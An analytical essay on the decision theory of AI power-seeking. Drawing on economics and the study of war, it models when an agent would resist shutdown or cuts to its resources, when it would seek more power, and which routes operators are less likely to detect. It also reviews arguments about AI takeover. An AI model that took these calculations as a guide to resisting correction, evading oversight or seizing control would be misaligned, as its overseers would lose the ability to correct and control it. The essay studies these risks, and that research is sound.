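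With a threshold, the balance changes abruptly. A system that needs 8 units to run a job, and has no use for fewer, cares only about whether it ends up with at least 8. At 9 units, it would accept almost any chance of failure to avoid a cut to 4, because total failure is no worse than the cut. At 6 units, it would accept almost any chance of failure to reach 11, because what it has is useless. Operators who keep a system just below the threshold therefore give it as strong a motive to seek power as it would have to resist being pushed back below. At 14 units, the system has no reason to resist losing 5, because it would still have 9.

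An agent whose goal needs only modest resources comes closest to the ordinary picture of an agent that defends what it has and wants no more. At 10 units, the agent in the table gains nothing from an increase and loses 5 units of utility from a cut. Well below 10, it weighs gains and losses equally, and at 15 it can give up 5 units without losing any utility.

The kind of power an agent wants also depends on how many outcomes would satisfy it, as the earlier three-outcome example showed. An agent that Tarsney would call easy to please may look defensive because it mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent may look ambitious because it wants to make a few good outcomes more likely.

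Uncertainty about future supply gives even a modest agent a reason to seek more power than it needs. If there is a 20 percent chance that a fault will destroy 5 of its units, an agent with 10 units has an expected utility of 9. With 15 units it would be sure of 10, so the 5 spare units are worth 1. Losing 5 units would reduce its expected utility from 9 to 4, so the loss is still five times as large as the gain.

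The last goal in the table has increasing returns over part of its range. Each extra unit there is worth more than the one before, so the utility function is convex. Control over other people or systems may work this way if a few more votes, permissions or machines let the agent overcome all opposition. With 10 units, the agent has a 15 percent chance of achieving its goal, and it would gain far more from 5 extra units than it would lose from a cut of 5. Even if a failed attempt to reach 15 units would leave it with 5, it should try as long as the chance that the attempt fails is below 87.5 percent. An agent with 15 units that faces a cut to 10 should resist up to the same chance of failure, if failed resistance would also leave it with 5.

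Increasing returns can't continue forever in Tarsney's model. Its decision trees have finitely many possible outcomes, so utility has a maximum, which an agent with absolute power can always reach. He adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because expected utility changes smoothly as the set of available lotteries changes. An agent that otherwise has little influence over what happens may therefore give up a lot or take large risks for a chance of near-absolute power. Once it has such power, it has almost nothing left to gain, and any serious loss of power could greatly reduce its expected utility.

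The value of the last steps toward control depends on how resources turn into control and on what the agent can expect without it, so Tarsney's argument doesn't show that those steps are always the most valuable. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good if they don't seek power. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of its best outcome while its operators remain in charge, absolute power can add at most 5 percentage points to that chance, however few resources the agent has now.

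## Costs, detection, and the consequences of doing nothing

An agent has little reason to take risks to gain or keep power if it expects a good outcome without doing so. It has more reason if it expects a bad outcome, and an agent threatened with losing power often expects a worse outcome than one that merely has a chance to gain it. The costs and the chance of failure can also differ between the two situations.

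Let s be the state the agent reaches if its attempt succeeds, f the state it reaches if the attempt fails, and d the default outcome, which it gets if it does nothing. The attempt costs c units of utility whether or not it succeeds, and it fails with probability q. Subtracting the cost from the gain in the earlier formula, we find that the agent should act when

q < [u(s) − u(d) − c] / [u(s) − u(f)].

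The numerator is the utility the agent gains by succeeding instead of doing nothing, minus the cost of trying. The denominator is the difference in utility between success and failure. Any difference between the risks an agent should accept to gain power and to keep it must come from the utilities of success, failure and doing nothing, or from the cost of trying. The table varies these four quantities for the agent whose utility is the square root of its power and who could end with 9, 4 or 0 units.

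| Situation | u(s) | u(d) | u(f) | Cost | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| The attempt is costly | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| Doing nothing means complete shutdown | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shutdown, and the attempt is costly | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5/6 |
| Shutdown, and failure also undoes past work | 3 | 0 | −17 | 0 | 3/20 |

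If doing nothing would leave the agent with 4 units of utility, a cost of 0.5 halves the risk it will accept, and a cost of 1 rules out the attempt. An agent facing shutdown has 3 units to gain instead of 1, so a cost of 0.5 only lowers the risk it will accept from 1 to 5/6.

With no cost and a default of 0, the agent should resist if it has any chance of success. Threatening to take all its power if it resists won't deter it, because it expects to lose all its power anyway. Punishment deters an agent by making failure worse than doing nothing, and here the two are equally bad. To deter it, the operators would have to threaten something worse than shutdown, as in the last row of the table, or raise the cost of resisting.

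Operators could also improve the default by letting the agent keep some power when it complies. If it keeps 1 unit, its threshold falls from 1 to 2/3, and if it keeps 4, the threshold falls to 1/3. Because of the square-root function, the first unit discourages resistance as much as the next three combined. Operators who want to reduce an agent's power without provoking resistance may therefore be considerably safer if they leave it a small amount.

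An agent trying to gain power can have as much reason to gamble as one facing shutdown. If it has nothing and expects to get nothing, it should gamble for 9 units at any odds. Threats of shutdown also leave an agent expecting nothing, but most offers of more power don't. So when a test of an AI system compares a shutdown threat with a chance to acquire something extra, the two cases also differ in what the agent will have if it does nothing.

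### Detection and punishment

An agent's attempt often fails because somebody notices it. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed a simple model of how the prospect of punishment affects someone who is thinking of breaking the law. If Y is what the offence brings in, p the probability of conviction and F the money equivalent of the punishment, the expected utility of the offence is

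p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources in another way. Becker concluded that offenders need not have different basic motives from everyone else, since differences in their benefits and costs can explain what they do. Differences in benefits and costs can also explain why the earlier agent resisted cuts but never tried to acquire more, without assuming different basic motives.

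Raising either p or F makes an offence less attractive, but which has more effect depends on the offender's attitude to risk. Suppose the square-root agent could seize enough power to have 9 units. Its operators notice 40 percent of attempts and respond by taking away 4.5 of the 9 units. Trying has an expected utility of about 2.65, so an agent that would otherwise have 4 units, and so a utility of 2, should try. If the operators double detection to 80 percent, the expected utility of trying falls to 2.30 and the agent should still try. If they leave detection at 40 percent and take all 9 units, it falls to 1.80 and the agent should not. Each change doubles the expected penalty from 1.8 units to 3.6, but the heavier penalty deters an agent with diminishing marginal utility more.

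An agent with a linear goal would respond equally to the two changes, and an agent with increasing returns to power would respond more to detection. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally think certainty of punishment deters more than severity. If they are right, his model implies that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face. Operators who don't know how an AI system values power can't tell from the theory alone whether to focus on better monitoring or harsher penalties.

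Because catching offenders costs money and raising a fine need not, Becker found that if offenders are risk-neutral or risk-averse, society can in principle minimize its losses with a very small chance of conviction and a very large punishment. This approach is limited where power is concerned, because operators can't take more than everything the agent has. Suppose the square-root agent would otherwise have 4 units, and total loss is the worst thing that can happen to it. To deter it, operators must defeat more than a third of its attempts, because they can't make up for a lower rate with a harsher punishment.

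Severe punishments can also make enforcement less likely. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very high. A company that depends on an AI system might be just as reluctant to shut it down over a minor breach, and a system that knew this would discount the threat. A smaller penalty that the company would actually impose could deter the system more.

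### Whether gaining or keeping is easier to notice

Operators will probably notice an agent gaining power more readily than keeping power it already has. Gaining resources usually requires an action, such as opening an account, buying hardware or copying files to another machine, and these actions tend to leave records. The resources may also come from someone who will miss them. But an agent can sometimes keep a permission just by saying nothing when its operators forget to revoke it. Its silence creates no event for them to find, so they may not notice unless they check.

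But operators who order a cut in an agent's power know what should have happened and when, and they can check the list of permissions the next morning. They may have no such reason to look for a slow increase, particularly if each purchase is small and the agent can justify it as part of its ordinary work. Operators are certain to notice an agent that openly refuses an order, but they may be grateful to one that gradually takes on extra duties. So neither keeping power nor gaining it is always safer for the agent, and anyone who claims that AI systems will find keeping it safer needs to specify what their operators record and check.

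Operators also have to be able to act on what they notice. Suppose an agent's secret attempt to acquire servers has a 50 percent chance of being detected, and operators can recover the servers in 80 percent of those cases, so the attempt fails 40 percent of the time. If the agent instead refuses to hand servers back, the operators always notice, but they can override the refusal only 30 percent of the time because other customers depend on the machines. An agent that acts only when the chance of failure is below a threshold of 1/3 should refuse openly but not acquire secretly, even though the refusal is easier to detect.

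An agent can often use the power it already has to defend that power. Suppose its chance of winning a dispute equals its share of the total power on both sides, and its operators have 3 units. With 9 units, it has a 25 percent chance of failing to stop a cut. With 4 units, it has a 43 percent chance of failing to gain more. If success would leave it with 9 units, doing nothing with 4 and failure with none, it should act in either dispute only if the chance of failure is below 1/3, so it should fight the cut and not try to expand. This seems to be one of the more general reasons to expect coherent agents to defend power more readily than they seek it. The effect is weaker when the disputed power wouldn't help the agent win the dispute, and it can reverse if whoever moves first gains an advantage from surprise.

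### The best benign alternative

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that capable AI agents will by default have reasons to gain and maintain power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. He later decided that he had stated this idea too vaguely, since an agent can have some reason to seek power and a better reason not to. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) compares an AI's favourite plan for taking over the world with its "best benign alternative", meaning its favourite plan that involves no takeover. It also applies the comparison to lesser forms of power-seeking, such as interfering with shutdown.

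The result depends on how satisfied the AI would be with the benign alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, and how much it objects to what it would have to do to take over. It also depends on the chance of success and on how bad a failed attempt would be. These factors roughly match the terms of the rule above, with the AI's objections included in the cost term. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might refuse to gain power by deceit but keep it by openly declining an order.

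The benign alternative can be better than the default outcome, because the agent may have acceptable options besides doing nothing. Suppose the agent with 9 units can appeal against a cut to 4, with an even chance of success. The appeal is worth 2.5 to it, so its threshold for resisting by other means falls from 1/3 to 1/6. An agent with 4 units that could apply for 9, with the same chance of success, would also have a threshold of 1/6. If operators consider only appeals or only applications, they create a difference between keeping and gaining power that does not come from the agent's values.

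Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* describes an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She has roughly an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then move abroad and live under another name. If she fails, she may just find that she can't get in, or the police may catch her. The value of success therefore depends on the conditions in which she would have the money, and the value of failure is an average over several ways of failing. Similarly, an AI that has to hide its extra processors may get less use from them than if it had permission to use them.

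Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover avoid most of this complexity by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If success is practically certain, failure hardly matters. If there are many routes, the AI can probably find one that it doesn't object to. It then needs to value takeover only slightly more than the alternative. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world in order to keep checking that it has done so. Suppose this AI is already 99.9 percent sure of its paperclip, and a failed takeover would destroy the paperclip. If being certain of the paperclip is worth 1 and having no paperclip is worth 0, the AI should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is below 0.1 percent, so a 1 percent chance would be more than enough to deter it.

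If its operators announced they would melt down the paperclip, the same AI would have a default of 0 and should resist at almost any odds. Its values would be unchanged, but it would go from one of the easiest agents to deter to one of the hardest.

A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objected that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would value the best benign alternative at very close to zero. The commenter expected almost no overlap between its values and ours, and doubted that people could bind themselves to share the future with an AI in return for its cooperation. If so, the AI is always in the position of the agent facing shutdown, even when nobody is threatening it.

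Utility has no natural zero, so "close to zero" has to mean close to the utility of failure. The strength of the objection therefore depends on where the benign alternative lies between failure and success, which depends heavily on how the AI values very large amounts of power. Suppose it gets 4 units if it cooperates, 1,000,000 if it takes over and none if it fails. The square-root agent would accept up to a 99.8 percent chance of failure. An agent that values each of the first 10 units equally and has no use for more would accept up to 60 percent. The objection is strong for an AI that could make good use of everything it might seize, and weak for one with modest goals. It applies to keeping power as well as gaining it, because an agent that places almost no value on its present position has little to defend.

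The researcher Matthew Barnett replied to Carlsmith that even an AI with very different values might do better by compromising. An AI that wanted paperclips could seek the right to own its labour, then sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips. A violent takeover would use up resources and might fail, and other AIs whose plans it threatened would have reason to fight back. Barnett stressed that even an easy takeover may not be worth attempting, because the AI may gain little more from it than from compromise.

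Suppose an AI would win a war with a probability of 85 percent, and the war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. If the AI's goal is linear in resources, a settlement that gives it 70 percent of the original total is better than war, which gives it 68 percent on average. Barnett pointed out that almost everyone lives among more powerful parties with different values who have not violently dispossessed them. But laws protect most of these people, and much of the dispute is about whether such laws would restrain an AI stronger than those who enforce them. Another commenter replied that an AI could also take over by persuasion or lobbying, and Barnett conceded that his argument didn't cover a lawful and peaceful handover of control.

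### Usefulness and pursuit

Barnett's paperclip maker gives up on takeover for practical reasons. An agent may also give up on takeover because it cares about the people who would suffer. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't rob a bank even though the money would be useful, and he therefore denies that the usefulness of power shows that agents will pursue it.

In the decision rule, an agent's concern for others lowers the value of success. Suppose the agent with 4 units can reach 9 only by ruining people it cares about, so that success is worth 1.5 to it instead of 3. The default is worth 2, so the agent won't try even if it is certain to succeed. Concern for others can reduce resistance to a cut in the same way, but only if resistance would harm them too. For example, an agent might be unwilling to take processors from a hospital but willing to keep ones that nobody else needs.

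Thorstad also criticizes an attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. They considered an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each, and asked what it would do if the same rewards were shuffled among the states in every possible way. If one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers, and more besides, at least as many shufflings favour the first action as the second. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

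Turner and colleagues conjectured from this that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that this is a separate claim that needs its own argument, and the decision rule supports him. The square-root agent accepts any chance of failure below 100% to avoid shutdown, but at most a 1/3 chance to go from 4 units to 9. A proof that an agent will resist losing everything therefore doesn't show how hard it will try to get more.

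Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem favours going there over staying active. Either designers can make agents harmless by adding a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. He also doubts that shuffling rewards reveals much about a particular agent, which acts on the rewards it has. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, no matter how many other arrangements of its rewards would lead it to stay on.

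These criticisms show that the proof doesn't establish a general tendency to disempower humanity, but they don't show that AI systems will have values that would hold them back. Thorstad offers some evidence that they might. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was no longer among the best, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognize an atrocity, but much weaker evidence about what an AI agent would do if it had a real chance to gain power or was about to lose some.

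### Preventive war and promises that don't bind

Barnett's comparison of takeover with compromise resembles an old problem in the study of war. Since fighting destroys resources, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Part of his answer is that states may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. He also argued that they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement, which gives a state that expects to lose power a reason to attack.

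Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 each year, and each state values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. The whole stream is worth 10. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but from next year on that probability would be only 0.3. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 2. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the declining state and 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to the rising one. Both would prefer an agreement that gave them 6 and 4.

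Once the balance has shifted, however, a war is worth only 1 to the declining state. The rising state can then demand 90 percent of the benefits every year, which leaves its rival just willing to accept. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state can expect only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 in all. It gets 5 by fighting, so it attacks. In general, if p₁ is the rising state's present chance of winning, p₂ its later chance, δ the weight of next year's benefits relative to this year's and C the declining state's cost of war, Fearon finds that it will attack when

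δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)².

A declining state may attack even if it doesn't fear being attacked later, because of the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker. Neither side needs to misjudge the other's strength or intentions, or change its own values. In 1914, for instance, Russia's growing military power alarmed German leaders. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but no one could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

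Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that a shift in power has to be large and fast to cause war. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can offset each year's change with a concession that year. If both sides are very patient and war destroys a share w of all the benefits, fighting is certain when the declining side's chance of victory will fall in one step by more than w/(1 − w). When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the fall must exceed 25 percentage points. When it destroys half, no fall is large enough.

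A state that expects to rise has the opposite incentive. It should accept poor terms now, because its position will improve if it waits. So a declining state may look aggressive and a rising one patient, even though both have the same kind of utility function and neither is loss-averse. The difference comes from what each expects if there is no war.

Small losses can also provoke a fight if they make further losses easier to impose. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it believed that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell explains that a series of concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts power only slightly, but a concession that shifts it abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass, can. An AI agent might likewise fight hard to keep one minor permission if losing it would let its operators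 remove all the others. If it didn't have that permission, it should value gaining it just as highly.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one of them succeeds. The argument may also apply between an AI system and its operators. Suppose they ask the agent with 9 units to accept a cut to 4 during a short test and promise to restore the other 5 afterwards. If it fully trusts them, it has practically no reason to resist. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance they will keep the promise, complying is worth about 2.6 and its threshold is about 13 percent. If it is sure they will break the promise, its threshold is 1/3. It can't take its operators to court, and after the cut it will have less power to make them keep their word. A record of kept promises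 would therefore make it less inclined to resist, without changing its goals.

### Holders and challengers

When two animals contest a territory, the one that already holds it often fights for it and the newcomer retreats. This may be because the holder is stronger or knows the territory's value better. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker explained in 1976 that the pattern can persist even when neither is true. Two contestants that are equally strong and value the prize equally may still use possession to settle who gets it, because both do better that way than by fighting.

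Suppose two square-root agents have 4 secure units each and dispute 5 more. An agent that gets the 5 units ends with 9, worth 3, while one that retreats keeps its 4, worth 2. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser ends with nothing. As before, each agent should retreat if its chance of failure is above 1/3. If challengers always retreat, a holder that stands its ground can't fail, so it should not retreat. If holders always stand their ground, a challenger that fights fails half the time, so it should retreat. Neither can do better by departing from the convention on its own.

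Without any convention, in one equilibrium each agent fights two thirds of the time. At that rate, an agent that fights fails with probability 1/3, which makes it indifferent between fighting and retreating. Both agents fight in four contests out of nine, and each has an expected utility of 2, the same as it would get by always retreating. Under the ownership convention, nobody gets hurt, and an agent that is equally likely to be holder or challenger has an expected utility of 2.5.

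The same agent therefore fights as a holder and retreats as a challenger, which looks like loss aversion. Yet it would take the same risk in either role, and only its expectation of how its opponent will behave differs. The reverse convention, in which challengers fight and holders give way, would be equally stable, and under it the agent would seem to care more about gains. The convention also depends on opponents being well matched. A challenger with a failure chance of 1/4 should attack even a holder that is sure to fight back.

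An AI agent might learn such a convention from human behaviour or from dealing with other agents, but it isn't obvious who counts as the holder of the processors it runs on. If the agent and its operators both regard the operators as the holders, then under the convention the agent should give way over both the processors it uses now and any others it would like to have. If the agent counts as the holder of whatever it is using, it should stand firm over the processors it uses now but give way over the others. If each side considers itself the holder, both will fight.

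## Option value and losses that cannot be reversed

An agent that gives way in a dispute over power may not get another chance later. This matters most when the agent doesn't yet know how useful the power will be. If it still has the power when it finds out, it can choose whether to use it. Economists call the extra value of keeping such a choice open "option value."

Suppose an agent may want to use a cluster of processors next year. Using the cluster will cost 4 and bring in either 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent will learn which before deciding whether to use it. The agent's utility is the amount it earns, so diminishing marginal utility plays no part. If the agent holds the cluster, it will use it only if doing so brings in 10, for a profit of 6, so holding the cluster is worth 3. If the agent had to commit now, using the cluster would be worth only 5 − 4 = 1, so the other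 2 units are option value.

Suppose the agent doesn't have the cluster but can buy it next year for 2. It will buy only if the news is good, for a profit of 4, so its position is worth 2. If it could never get the cluster, its position would be worth 0. Losing the cluster for good is therefore a loss of 3, while having to wait a year to buy it is a loss of 1. The agent should pay up to three times as much to prevent the permanent loss as to avoid the delay.

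The difference reverses if the agent can gain the cluster only now but, after losing it, could buy it back next year for 2. Gaining the cluster then makes the agent better off by 3, and losing it makes the agent worse off by 1.

| What an agent without the cluster can do next year | Value of gaining it now | Cost of losing it now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody will sell it | 3 | 3 |
| Buy it for 2 | 1 | 1 |

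This agent's figures differ between rows but match across the gain and loss columns, whereas a loss-averse agent's would differ across the columns. Comparing a permanent loss with a postponed gain changes both the row and the column, so a difference between those two figures would not show loss aversion.

The rows differ because the agent learns what the cluster would bring in before deciding whether to use it. Without that information, holding the cluster would be worth 1, and buying it for 2 would never be worthwhile. The agent would then lose 1 whether it lost the cluster for good or had to wait for it.

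### Irreversible decisions about land

Economists worked out this kind of option value in the 1970s while studying whether to preserve natural areas. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered an irreversible development when the benefits of preservation were uncertain. Suppose an untouched valley earns nothing in the first of two periods and will be worth either 0 or 9 in the second, with equal probability, while a dam there would earn 5 in the second period. A planner who compares averages prefers the dam, since 5 is more than 4.5. But a planner who waits can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves valuable. Waiting is therefore worth 7 on average, so the planner should build at once only if the dam would earn more than 2 in the first period.

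If D is the later value of the dam and N the later value of the untouched valley, the option value is

E[max(D, N)] − max(E[D], E[N]),

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. The first term is what the planner can expect by choosing after the news, and the second is the best it can do by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who receives the news can always ignore it. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in the same year, and showed that people who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too readily.

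Environmental economists call this quantity quasi-option value because "option value" already had a meaning in their field that depended on risk aversion, and Arrow and Fisher's planner is risk-neutral. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It therefore requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls independent learning. An AI agent may have to hold some kinds of power to find out what they are worth. If only the holder of the cluster learns what it will bring in, an agent without it would have to decide next year without that information, and buying at a price of 2 wouldn't be worthwhile. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of 2, so the agent should pay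 up to 3 to gain the cluster now. It should also pay up to 3 to avoid losing it, because after a loss it would have no way to learn what the cluster will bring in.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that this option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. An agent that expects to learn little therefore has little reason of this kind to protect its choices. He also found that some of the conclusions change when planners can develop any fraction of the land instead of all or none. The same complication arises when operators can remove an agent's power piece by piece. If the agent could later rebuild the cluster from one processor, it would give up little flexibility by surrendering the others.

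Irreversibility can also count against acquiring power. The OECD notes that money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet, can be as hard to recover as a lost forest. An agent that would have to buy such equipment to expand has a reason to wait and see whether it will need it. Once it owns the equipment, it has a reason to keep it, since it would have to pay again if it gave the equipment up and later wanted it back.

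### Dixit's two thresholds

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how Arrow and Fisher's idea relates to separate research on business investment. One of the main models in that research is Avinash Dixit's 1989 account of when firms enter and leave a market.

In Dixit's model, a firm can open a plant at a cost of k and close it at a cost of l, and it can't recover either sum. The plant makes one unit of output a year at a running cost of w, and sells it at a price P that keeps changing by unpredictable percentages. The interest rate is ρ. If the firm expected the price never to change, it would open the plant when P was above w + ρk, which covers the running cost and the interest on the opening cost. It would close the plant when P was below w − ρl. When the price is uncertain, the firm opens only at a higher threshold, P_H,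 and closes only at a lower one, P_L:

P_H > w + ρk and P_L < w − ρl.

Between the two thresholds, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active, even though both face the same price and have the same aims.

To find the thresholds, let G(P) be the value of having an open plant minus the value of being idle, when the price is P. If the price rises on average at a rate μ, which must be below ρ, then

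G(P) = P/(ρ − μ) − w/ρ + A·P^(−α) − B·P^β.

The first two terms give the value of running the plant forever. The third is the value of being able to close it, and the fourth is the value of being able to open it later, which the firm uses up when it opens. The exponents α and β depend on the interest rate and on how the price moves. The remaining unknowns, A, B and the two thresholds, follow from four conditions:

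G(P_H) = k, G(P_L) = −l, G′(P_H) = 0 and G′(P_L) = 0.

At the upper threshold, the plant is worth exactly what it costs to open, and at the lower one, getting rid of it is worth what it costs to close. The last two conditions require the slope of G to be zero at both thresholds, since otherwise the firm could do better by acting slightly earlier or later.

In Dixit's main numerical case, running the plant costs 1 a year, opening it costs 4 and closing it is free. The interest rate is 2.5 percent, and the price has no trend but fluctuates by about 10 percent a year. A firm that expected the price to stay constant would open above 1.10 and close below 1.00. With these fluctuations, it opens only when the price reaches about 1.47 and closes only when it falls to about 0.77. An active firm will therefore keep running at a loss for a while, because it would have to pay 4 to reopen if the price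 recovered.

At a price of 1.2, an idle firm should wait, even though the plant's expected earnings are worth twice the cost of opening it. The plant would earn 0.2 a year on average, which is worth 8 at 2.5 percent interest, and opening costs 4. But being idle, with the right to open later, is worth about 10.59, while having an open plant is worth about 13.54, or 9.54 after paying to open it.

The plant adds about 2.95 to the firm's value at this price, whether or not the firm already has it, so an idle firm won't pay 4 to open it and an active firm won't close it for nothing. An idle firm should accept an open plant for 2, and an active firm should close its plant if keeping it requires a single fee of 3.50. The firm is reluctant to change because opening the plant costs 4 while closing it brings in nothing. If those two amounts were equal, the firm would make the same choice from either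 position.

If opening and closing are both free, both thresholds equal the running cost of 1, and the firm runs the plant whenever the price is above 1. The band between the thresholds narrows slowly as the costs fall, roughly in proportion to their cube root when they are small. With an opening cost of 0.04 instead of 4, the band is still about a fifth as wide, and the firm opens at about 1.07 and closes at about 0.94. A tester might easily overlook a cost that small and conclude that the firm was attached to whatever it was already doing.

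*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, extends the analysis to a broad range of ways conditions might change. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. The band still tends to widen as unrecoverable costs rise, but greater volatility can widen or narrow it, depending on the kind of uncertainty. More persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave, presumably because a firm that expects bad conditions to last has less reason to wait for better ones.

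A coherent AI agent could behave like Dixit's firm. If it acquired servers when they were very useful, it might refuse to release them after they became only slightly useful, while an otherwise identical agent without servers would not try to get any. This inertia would protect operators when it kept an agent from acquiring servers, but frustrate them when they wanted an agent to release servers it already had. Loss aversion can produce similar inertia, but a loss-averse agent would remain reluctant to switch even if switching were free.

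### What most goals favour

Option value depends on what an agent wants, since an open choice is worthless if the agent would never use it. To find out whether most goals favour keeping choices open, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used the model of states and rewards that Thorstad criticized in its 2021 version. They define power as a number, the average over many possible goals of how well the agent could do from a given state:

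POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the current state s, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, including R(s). The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards.

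Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two. With n options, the average of the largest is n/(n + 1). Going from one option to two adds 1/6, and going from two to three adds only 1/12. On average over goals, an agent with two options would therefore lose more by losing one than it would gain from a third, although gaining a second option adds exactly as much power as losing it takes away.

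Their theorem on keeping options open, which uses shuffled rewards, favours an action that leads to a copy of everything another action offers, however much the agent discounts the future. If the favoured action also leads to another future that could be strictly best for some goal, it is optimal for more of the shufflings than the other action.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a room where it can choose outcome X or Y, and the second leads only to outcome Z. If the outcomes have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them, and in four of these the best outcome is X or Y. If the agent already has access to the first room and its operators ask it to use the second door instead, it refuses in those four cases and keeps its options. If it is heading to Z and discovers that it can enter the first room, it enters in the same four cases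 and gains options. The theorem applies equally to keeping and gaining options, as long as both reduce the agent's reward by the same amount.

Another result concerns agents that care only about their average reward over the long run. For most arrangements of the rewards, such an agent won't settle permanently in any given state if it could settle in others. A robot may pass through the middle of a room, but it probably won't stay there forever. It can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it must avoid shutdown altogether if it is not to stay there. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring system.

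Reversible moves matter much less to a patient agent. If the agent can go from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, then in the theory their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, this limit is 0.01. The agent therefore has little reason to prevent a loss it can undo at will, or to rush to take something it can take at any time.

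An action that offers more options may not suit most goals. Suppose one action leads to Z for certain, and another offers a choice of two gambles between X and Y, one with a 70 percent chance of X and the other with a 70 percent chance of Y. If the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, the certain outcome is better than either gamble in four of the six ways to assign them to X, Y and Z. The theorem doesn't apply to this choice because the gambles don't include a copy of the certain outcome.

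By the measure of power used in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, the action that leads to greater power isn't always optimal for most goals. The paper gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Power is an average over goals, so a position can score highly by being very good for a few of them. For example, a position worth 0.9 under one goal and 0.5 under each of two others has a higher average than a position worth 0.6 under all three, but the second position is better for two of the three goals.

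### Gallow's narrower conclusion

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were chosen at random. He finds that in a single choice between two actions, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. In longer sequences of choices, she tends to favour actions that leave her more choices later.

In his main example, Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes and she has no prior reason to prefer any of them, there is only a 1/10 chance that today's is her favourite, so she will probably wait. He also finds that she is biased towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many cases, towards keeping her present desires. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and he points out that having more options can be a nuisance if comparing them takes effort.

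Gallow uses Russian roulette to illustrate the difference between having more choices and staying alive. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game with her alive, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with playing, because there is only one way to stop immediately and many ways to stop later. Gallow concludes that if she picks a plan and sticks to it, random desires make her much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

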